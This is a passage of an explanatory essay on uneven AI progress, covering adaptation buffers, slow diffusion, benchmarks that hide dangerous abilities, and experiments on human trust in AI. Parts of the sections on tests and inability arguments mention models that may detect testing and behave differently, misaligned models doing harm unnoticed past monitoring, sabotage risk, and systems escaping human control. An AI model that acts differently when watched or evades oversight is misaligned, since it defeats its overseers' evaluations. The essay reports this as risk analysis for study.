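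A delay gives a definite benefit for as long as it holds, but it depends on the cooperation of every developer near the frontier, including those in other countries. IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. The fictional agency needs 10 months to prepare, so it would run out of time if it had only those seven months after an ability appeared at the frontier. A good forecast could give it the other three months without anyone's cooperation, but a bad one could lead it to prepare for the wrong threat.

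Toner warns that buffers may be too short. Toner does not "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and perhaps a loss of control over AI itself. Even a single threat could arrive too quickly or require changes that are too hard to make. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would leave no buffer, because a buffer exists only if an ability appears first in models that few people control.

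Uneven progress can help institutions prepare by letting adaptation buffers open in different years. The buffers alone are not an argument for jaggedness, because they would exist even if AI improved evenly. But the buffers for hacking, biological weapons and fraud would then open and close at about the same time, which is the situation that defeats the fictional agency. Uneven progress loses this advantage if AI moves fast enough to squeeze all the buffers together, as in the scenario that worries Toner.

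### Weak areas and defenders

When an AI system is strong in one area, its weaknesses in others can delay harm and give institutions more time to prepare. Morris and colleagues argue that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on one skill. A very uneven system may need a person to fill the gaps in a plan that spans several fields, so they think it arguably poses a lower risk of escaping human control than an equally strong but more even one. They also warn that a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field may lack the common sense to use it safely.

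Weak areas in AI give institutions more time to prepare for accidents and runaway systems than for deliberate misuse, unless few people have the skill the AI lacks. When a system needs a person's help, an honest user has a chance to stop it, but a criminal will provide the help. For instance, if a plan stalls because AI cannot order laboratory supplies, it can continue as soon as someone orders them.

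Where AI is strong, it can help defenders if they get access first. Just Security reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, in April 2026, it released the model only to about 50 industry partners so that they could strengthen their defences. Some people argue that only the frontier matters, because whoever has the best model can defend against anything weaker. Toner thinks this approach works to some extent in some cases, but treats it as only one part of using a buffer well.

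AI's ability to find software flaws is promising for defenders, because they can use it just as attackers can. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful AI often shifts the advantage towards defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers discover them. Google, for example, has used language models to improve its automated testing of open-source software.

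IAPS disagrees and thinks attackers have stronger incentives to automate their work and fewer barriers to doing so. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that most stages of a cyberattack used to need skilled people. If AI can replace those people, attackers can launch far more attacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

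People disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. A large software company can search its code with a new model and fix what it finds within days. A small hospital has to wait for its suppliers to issue a fix, and then needs someone to install it. Early access does little for the hospital unless the companies with access also repair the software the hospital uses.

Narayanan told Cotra that if the balance shifted towards attackers as AI improved, that would be a reason to consider slowing down, but saw no evidence of such a shift in any field in 2025. Narayanan also wanted better ways to measure such shifts, and regretted that nobody had repeated the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2016. It set automated systems against one another, so defences had to respond in seconds and protect a complex system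 without human help. Testing attack and defence together in this way is a better measure of society's preparedness than a hacking score alone.

### The order in which abilities arrive

An AI ability that arrives early can change how well a society copes with later challenges. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that early changes affect who has power, which tools people have and how they think about AI, so the likely order of events should influence what people do now.

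Forethought, a research group, imagines three paths that AI progress could take. On the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough in automated AI research suddenly produces extremely advanced systems. Institutions then face the hardest problem about as prepared as they are today. On the second, AI drives growth across the economy before that breakthrough. People gain experience managing AI agents, but governments may struggle to keep up with industry, and many workers may lose their jobs. On the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If this goes well, governments will understand their situation much better when they face later challenges.

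Each path calls for different preparation. Forethought thinks a sudden breakthrough would make it especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. If AI improves decision-making first, it makes more sense to lay the groundwork for ambitious cooperation, which better tools might later make possible.

Governments and funders may also be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive, since they can invest in some before others and speed up or slow down their adoption. Forethought generally wants tools for understanding and coordination to come early. It also argues that people today have an advantage in working on early changes, because they can predict these better than later ones and nobody else will get the chance to work on them, whereas later problems may attract more people and a great deal of AI labour.

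Forethought's hope is more ambitious than the agency example, in which the agency only avoids having too much to do at once. Forethought hopes that each stage will leave society better equipped for the next. But an early stage could also leave society worse equipped. An early economic boom could leave it divided and distracted, and AI systems that people rely on for information could mislead them. The time between challenges would then be less useful, because the institutions that needed it would be weaker.

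Forethought is more confident that the order of changes matters than it is about what the order will be. The evidence since its essay came out is mixed. METR estimates that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, which suggests that the automation of AI research is among the early changes, as on the first and most dangerous path. But AI's effects elsewhere are already more visible than Forethought imagined for that path, so institutions have at least had some practice in dealing with them.

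### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to expect time to prepare. They argue that even if AI's abilities jump, its effects on society will be gradual, because a new method must pass through several stages before it changes much, and each stage has its own speed limit. Invention produces the method, and innovation turns it into useful products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, often with changes to organizations and laws.

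Electricity is their main historical example. Factories gained little productivity from it for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station. Owners first had to rearrange whole buildings around production lines and change how they organized, hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier research, they and their colleagues examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was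 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

This argument fits well with uneven progress, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to reach different parts of the economy at different times. A hospital regulator could learn from what happened in marketing or software. It would also have more time than AI benchmarks suggest, because it would need to keep pace with the spread of AI through hospitals, which would only be starting when the first model passed a medical exam.

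The data on adoption are harder to interpret. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day, but that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Some barriers evidently last only until a developer redesigns the product, and an institution that counted on such a barrier could lose its extra time in a week. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people got used to the internet gradually in the 1990s, as prices fell and more websites appeared, whereas new AI abilities reach everyone at once. A school or firm therefore has to decide how to respond straight away, even if it takes years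 to change how it works.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. But in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both camps agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until it could do virtually everything that top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if developers built and deployed such AI within a decade, its effects would not be normal at all. The argument that slow diffusion gives institutions time to prepare therefore applies while AI still has important weak areas, but both sides accept that it could stop applying once those are gone.

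In the joint statement, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but mathematical results from 2026 have already made that forecast outdated. The diffusion argument allows for rapid gains in ability, so these results do not refute it, but they mean institutions may reach the slow part of the process sooner than either side expected.

Misuse is the most important exception. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. Cotra had put a similar point to Narayanan in 2025. The most cautious hospitals and law firms may take decades to adopt AI, but one user is enough to cause the first serious harm, and regulation does not slow illegal uses as it does helpful ones.

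On misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue separately that society can build enough resilience and that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers. They accept that rivals can match frontier abilities within months, but think testing models before release could give defenders more time. They prefer resilience to restriction, and regulators have also had to choose between the two.

Slow diffusion can even make institutions more vulnerable to attackers who use AI. Long procurement, old software and caution about new tools delay a hospital's use of AI for diagnosis, which gives more time to prepare for job losses or faulty medical software. But the same obstacles can also delay the hospital's use of AI for security, so it responds more slowly to an attacker who can start using a new model on the day it comes out.

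## How can weak areas hide dangerous strong ones?

Slow diffusion and adaptation buffers give an institution time, but it can use that time only if it notices something is coming. Blind spots can form even when much of the evidence is public, because people may combine many results into one number, test the wrong field, stop testing too early, or pay more attention to AI's failures than to its successes.

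### Averages and general levels

Imagine a model that scores 50 out of 100 in each of ten fields. One successor gains 5 points in every field, so its average rises to 55. Another gains 45 points in chemistry and nothing in the other nine, so its average rises to 54.5. On a chart of averages, both look like modest upgrades of about the same size, but the second model might be able to help someone make a poison that its predecessor could not help with. Reporting scores for a few broad categories may not solve this, because a "science" score could still hide the chemistry gain. Morris and colleagues warn that too few categories can hide important peaks, although too many make a profile unwieldy.

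A milder version of this happened at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. In mid-July, the company's most capable model was one it called Model 2 and used only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated Model 2 as slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, better in some areas and worse in others. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic knew about this gain because it had run the test. An outsider who had heard only "slightly more capable" would have missed a large improvement in an ability that could speed up progress in all the others.

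Even people who know all of an AI system's strengths and weaknesses can focus on the wrong ones. Much of the debate about AI concerns when it will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means matching the breadth of human abilities. Morris and colleagues define progress towards AGI by the ability a system has across the board, including in its weak areas. A government that planned to act once AI reached AGI would therefore wait for the weak areas to improve. Morris and colleagues think very uneven systems could transform parts of society long before then.

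They still consider the floor worth tracking. They think a higher floor makes new peaks more likely, and that a system with very little memory or planning ability probably won't have large effects, however good it is at mathematics. But the floor doesn't indicate which peak will come next.

### Judging AI by its best or its worst

People can look at the same results and disagree about how fast AI is improving. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, attributes this partly to whether they judge AI by its best performance or its worst. The best performance keeps rising, but every model so far makes basic mistakes at something, so progress looks slower to people who focus on the worst.

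Whether an AI's best or worst performance matters more depends on the use. The best matters more when one success is enough, as in mathematics, where a single correct proof settles a question however many attempts failed before it. When one failure can be catastrophic, the worst matters more, and Coey gives the example of a chatbot that causes psychosis in a user. Both matter for self-driving cars, which need superhuman sensing and must also avoid mistakes that no human driver would make.

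For very uneven systems, Coey considers the worst performance a lagging indicator and relying on it "closer to the opposite of caution." By the time a system's worst performance matches people's, its average and best performance will be far beyond theirs. Judging by the worst is cautious in some other settings, and statisticians have a decision rule for it called minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

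People can miss dangerous strengths if they assume that the worst outcome comes from an AI's worst performance. That assumption mostly holds for a company that wants AI to run its payroll, where the worst outcome is a bad error in someone's pay. But for a government worried about misuse, the worst outcome comes from the AI's best performance, since an attacker may need only one thing to work. Judging AI by its best performance would still mislead an employer, who might wrongly expect a system that proves theorems to be able to run the accounts department.

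### Tests that miss or understate an ability

Developers' safety frameworks avoid the problem with averages by looking for strong capabilities in particular dangerous fields, but someone has to choose those fields. Anthropic's August report covers four kinds of threat: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and two categories of chemical and biological weapons. Such a list directs effort towards dangers that experts already take seriously. If AI became very good at something dangerous that was not on anyone's list, people might find out only by accident.

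Tests designed around human abilities make it more likely that a dangerous strength will go unnoticed. School exams, for example, don't measure whether someone can read a million lines of code in an afternoon, because no person can. It is hard to know how large this problem is, since nobody can count untested abilities.

Even a test in the right field can miss an ability. Passing a fair test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more attempts, clearer instructions, better tools or more computing time. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. A tester who stopped there could easily conclude that the model was incapable of the task, but a criminal who made a thousand attempts could expect about a hundred successes. Ordinary users may see even less of what a model can do because many people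 struggle to write good prompts, as Morris and colleagues point out.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR hoped this minimal set would quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried, and METR could not find the limit. It would have needed to develop more hard tasks to find the limit from testing alone. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to focus on. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

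For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The two evaluations suggest that even a specialist evaluator often has too little time to rule out an ability, though neither is evidence that METR underestimated a model.

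More testing would not help much if a model could tell it was being tested and behaved differently as a result. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report and concedes that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

### The last bottleneck

Consider a plan with five steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system succeeds at four of the steps 99% of the time and at the fifth only 10% of the time. If success at one step does not affect the others, the chance that the whole plan works is the product of the five:

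0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.10 ≈ 0.096

The whole plan works about 10% of the time. Making the four strong steps perfect would barely change that. But if a new model raises the weak step's success rate to 90%, the plan works about 86% of the time. Someone who had tracked only the overall result would see a ninefold jump, although four of the five steps had not changed.

A person who can already do the fifth step doesn't have to wait for the new model. Suppose this person succeeds at that step 90% of the time but has little technical skill and succeeds at each of the other four only 10% of the time.

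| Who does the work | Each of the first four steps | Fifth step | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI alone | 99% | 10% | about 10% |
| Person alone | 10% | 90% | about 0.01% |
| Person with today's AI | 99% | 90% | about 86% |
| Improved AI alone | 99% | 90% | about 86% |

The person gets the 86% immediately, while a test of today's AI alone still gives 10%. A test of the person alone would be even more misleading. To find the danger, a tester would have to record the AI's success at each step or give the AI to people and see what they achieved together.

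The weak step also hides how fast the strong ones are improving. If the AI had been only 50% reliable at each of the first four steps a year earlier, its overall success rate would have risen from 0.6% to 10% over the year, and most people would still call 10% a failure. The success rate of the person working with AI would have risen from about 6% to 86%.

Coey uses the same multiplication to explain when AI is economically valuable. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a firm can easily divide a job, it can give each task to whoever does it better and lose little from AI's weak areas. If the job is too messy to divide, the firm can only hand over bundles of tasks, and it gains little when each bundle mixes tasks AI does well with tasks it does badly. Criminals face the same constraint. They can easily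 separate buying equipment or making a phone call from the rest of a plan, but a person cannot easily supply good judgement if the plan needs it at every moment.

AI research is one example. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself. As in the five-step plan, people can do the steps that AI does badly.

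### Inability arguments

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was safe because it could not yet do something that harm would require. Such inability arguments have an advantage, because if a model cannot carry out an essential step, it doesn't matter much whether the model has bad aims or whether the company's safeguards work.

In the August report, Anthropic argued that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophe, partly because its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to do harm unnoticed. It combined this inability argument with claims that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent much of the harm misalignment could cause.

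Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

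So the risk was low mostly because the models were weak in some areas. While those weaknesses last, flaws in the other protections can go unnoticed for a long time, because no model is strong enough to expose them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological threats, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses.

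Reassurance based on what models can't do applies only to particular models at a particular time, so it goes out of date. The August report covered models that existed on July 15. By the time METR's review came out on October 20, METR had evaluated a newer model, Mythos 5.1. METR estimates that the pace of research at Anthropic has roughly doubled, so each such assessment may go out of date sooner than the one before.

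METR's reviews show the margin of safety narrowing. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

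The public had little way of knowing how close the models were. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a confidential version of the report and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

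Tests can also stop providing evidence that a model lacks an ability before the model gains that ability. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the claim that it could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR criticized the survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what people had learned since the model's release, including the results of METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. Months of public use are a demanding test of what a model can do, but the results come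 too late to help a company decide whether to release it.

These problems don't make an inability argument unsound while the model still lacks the ability. METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the evidence for them, and a company that ignored real limits would waste effort on dangers its models could not yet cause. The argument is most useful when the developer names the ability that would invalidate it, tests for that ability often and builds other protections in the meantime. If those protections take six months to build, the developer has to start at least six months before the model gains the ability, while the model still looks safe.

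### When a weakness really limits harm

Many of the most feared uses of AI need breadth as well as one strong skill, which is the best reply to the worry about blind spots. Morris and colleagues make this point about biological attacks, and the five-step calculation supports it. If the AI succeeds only 10% of the time at two steps instead of one, the whole plan works about 1% of the time. Fixing either weakness raises that to only about 9%. The success rate jumps only when both are fixed, so a careful observer has a chance to see the first improvement and prepare for the second.

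This reply is strongest when the weakness affects the whole task and nobody can easily make up for it. The faults that METR saw in Mythos 5, such as poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritize, could spoil a long project at almost any stage. A person correcting them would need the expertise to supervise most of the work. A system trying to escape human control might have nobody willing to help it.

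The reply is much weaker when only one step is missing and many people can do it. It is also weak when the harm needs just one strong skill, as some kinds of hacking may. Easy retries weaken it too. If failures at the weak step are due to chance, an attacker who can recognize a failure and freely try again needs 22 attempts to raise a 10% chance of success to 90%. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the model always fails, though, and METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability.

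Some weaknesses don't limit harm. Coey describes a model that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging a user's moral intent. If such a model got worse at judging intent, it would become more dangerous even though its overall score would fall.

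## Do people misjudge AI's strengths from its weaknesses?

The concern about blind spots depends partly on whether people who see AI fail at an easy task conclude that it must be bad at harder ones too. If they do, they will worry too little about abilities they haven't seen. Researchers have tested this by showing people some of an AI system's work and asking what else it can do. People do make this mistake, but the effect is modest, and the experiments give at least as much evidence that people trust AI too much.

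### Why an easy failure seems revealing

It is often sensible to judge a person for failing an easy task. Suppose a new employee is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong employees solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak employees solve 70% and 20%. Failing a hard problem lowers the chance that the new employee is strong from 50% to 33%, while failing an easy one lowers it to 14%.

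The same reasoning goes wrong for AI if what is easy for people isn't easy for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this mistake human projection and describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, a person correctly judges which tasks are hard for AI. If λ is 1, the person assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for AI as for people.

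To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test in August 2023. It got 82% right, with about the same accuracy on problems people found easy as on those they found hard. The researchers then paid 911 online participants small bonuses for accurately predicting its chance of solving particular problems.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems, which was roughly 10 points too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was roughly 15 points too low. Another 222 participants made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT did. So either people only partly expected AI to struggle with the problems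 humans find hard, or they thought AI was better at mathematics in general.

In a second stage, about 800 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw its answer to a different problem, and estimated again. This is close to a direct test of the blind-spot worry. In the regression results, participants lowered their estimates about 5 percentage points more after an easy failure than after a hard one, and raised them about 13 points more after a hard success than after an easy one. Failing an easy problem did therefore make people underrate AI at hard problems, but a problem's difficulty affected their estimates more when ChatGPT solved it than when it failed.

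### How far the lesson spreads

All those problems were mathematical, whereas the blind-spot worry is mostly about barely related abilities, such as laying out a chart and breaking into a computer. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects including arithmetic, law and moral philosophy.

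For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one did not change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs that would change people's minds. It predicted that a wrong answer would do this 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. One of its examples closely matches the worry about blind spots. If a model correctly answered a basic question about colour, people were unlikely to revise their view of whether it could answer a complex chemistry question, but they were more likely to if it got the colour question wrong.

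These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, but not by how much. Still, people usually didn't change their minds, which counts against the simplest version of the blind-spot claim. Someone who sees AI make an unreadable chart probably won't conclude that it can't hack. They will keep their earlier opinion of its hacking ability, which could be badly out of date.

By contrast, an earlier experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after they saw evidence that they weren't. Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation for the pattern Vafa and colleagues found might reconcile the two results. They suggest that people expect ability in mathematics to go with ability in physics, but not with ability in literature. If so, a failure will mislead people most about related skills. For instance,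 bad advice about laboratory safety might make someone doubt an AI system's chemistry, but not its programming.

Vafa and colleagues also show that a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user gives the first model only arithmetic and gets no mistakes. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, the user trusts it with every kind of mathematics and gets wrong answers to single-variable calculus questions.

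To look for this in real models, the researchers scored people's expectations of eight of them, the most capable being GPT-4. The score for each question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. When they counted as much as right ones, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569 out of 1. When they counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who would use AI only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. The researchers conclude that the largest models can make people overconfident. But the best score in that high-stakes test was only 0.392, from a much weaker model called Alpaca, and the beliefs came from a program that imitated the participants. The result is a reason to take overconfidence seriously, though a gap that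 small is weak evidence that it gets worse as models improve.

### What people do after seeing errors

To test whether people act on their stated beliefs, Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. Half saw misunderstandings that a person might make, and half saw stranger ones. In the researchers' hypothetical example, someone asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where in the car to install the seat would be an understandable error, while advice on brands of baby food would be a strange one.

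Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but trust in Dewey fell 75% more among people who saw the strange ones. When the researchers let people choose a link to either Dewey or some parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the strange answers chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% and 3.3% went on to use it, or about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on real use is much less certain. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the people it put off were probably making a mistake.

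*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, didn't find the same effect on use. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors planted in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

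Seeing more errors led people to bid less, with average bids of 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, against 25 cents for those who had seen errors on hard ones, but a gap that small could easily be chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones, though that effect was small too.

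The design may explain part of the disagreement. The errors followed an obvious pattern, and participants saw a summary of the results before bidding. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, so the average bid would stay the same. Anthis and colleagues think that a clear pattern may matter more to people than a humanlike one. For example, users trust calculators, even though calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else. If this is right, people can adapt to jaggedness when they see enough of it. This is rarely so easy with real models, because their errors don't depend simply on the size of a diagram and each new version changes the pattern.

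Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. People who read or watched more about AI showed no such difference. This suggests that easy errors mislead newcomers most, but the result is from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs repeating.

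### Trusting AI too much

AI's strengths can also hide its weaknesses. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the experiment that popularized the word "jagged", is the best-known evidence. In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks that the researchers had checked GPT-4 could do well. The rest used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this second problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

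| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand problem: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI also finished 12.2% more of the work and were about 25% faster. But on the brand problem, the two AI groups were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right than consultants without AI. The trained group did worst, although its gap with the untrained AI group was only marginally significant. It also spent about 11 minutes less on the problem than the consultants without AI, who took about 38. The consultants were skilled and working in their own field, and most could have solved the problem without AI.

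Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones (last row of the table). This is the most worrying result for institutions, because a manager who read only the final report would have had less chance of spotting an error than the consultant who made it.

The gains on the shoe tasks remained when design experts regraded the work. The loss was measured on a single problem that the researchers designed to make one model fail, so it shows what can happen when AI is wrong but not how often AI is wrong. The experiment also measured the consultants' work, not their beliefs about GPT-4, and some may have followed its advice to save time rather than because they trusted it.

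Dreyfuss and Raux found that people can come to overtrust AI even when they get plenty of feedback. They had 117 participants make 60 choices between giving a mathematics problem to a person or to AI, and told them each time whether their choice had succeeded. On easy problems, people succeeded 78% of the time and AI 66%. On hard ones, people succeeded 23% of the time and AI still 66%. The best policy was to use AI only for the hard problems, but when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a nameless black box, only 15% did. Many participants seem to have concluded from AI's success at hard problems that it must be better at easy ones too, and making it seem less human weakened that belief.

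Feedback mattered even more in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told each adviser which answer to argue for, so that some were always right and others always wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable advisers 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21% of the time. Those who got no feedback followed the reliable advisers 38% of the time and the unreliable ones 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds were equally persuasive.

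Participants began with high trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a comparison with human advisers, they followed AI 83% of the time and people 65%. The questions were deliberately hard. Test-takers in an earlier trial averaged 47% when choosing between two answers, so participants had little chance of catching errors themselves. This is a fair model of a patient asking about a diagnosis, but a weaker one of an expert asking about their own field.

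Jones and colleagues' result also shows that a weakness can reassure or warn people only if they notice it. The older experiments used ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4, which made many obvious mistakes. The flaws of newer models, such as Fable 5.2's joyless literature course, are harder to spot. If that continues, ordinary users will have fewer reasons to underrate AI and more chances to overrate it.

### Worried about AI in general, wrong about it in particular

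Many Americans are still concerned about AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

Other surveys found similar pessimism using different questions. In February 2026, 40% of Americans expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Fewer expected a negative effect on them personally (31%), and more expected a positive one (23%). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 42% expected a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17%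 a positive one, and that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

These polls measure something different from the experiments, so the worry they show doesn't rule out that AI's weaknesses falsely reassure people. *VET* (Morris, 2026) separates three kinds of belief about AI: whether it is good or bad, how well it works, and how fast it is improving and spreading. Someone can feel strongly about whether AI is good or bad without having an accurate view of how well it works. A translator might be angry about AI because it threatens translators' jobs, and still think that its translations are poor. The two views may support each other, since people who think AI is unreliable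 have a good reason to say that companies are moving too fast.

Measures of general trust have the same problem. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that good calibration means trusting a system where it is reliable and doubting it where it isn't, which an overall level of trust can't show. For example, the average estimate of ChatGPT's mathematics among Dreyfuss and Raux's participants was off by only 2 points. A poll would have found them very well informed, but they were wrong about both the easiest and the hardest problems. Similarly, a country could be about as worried about AI as it should be and still prepare for the wrong things. The fact that two thirds of the public want more regulation gives a government a reason to act, but doesn't help it decide whether to start with hacking, fraud or faulty medical advice.

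### From individuals to officials

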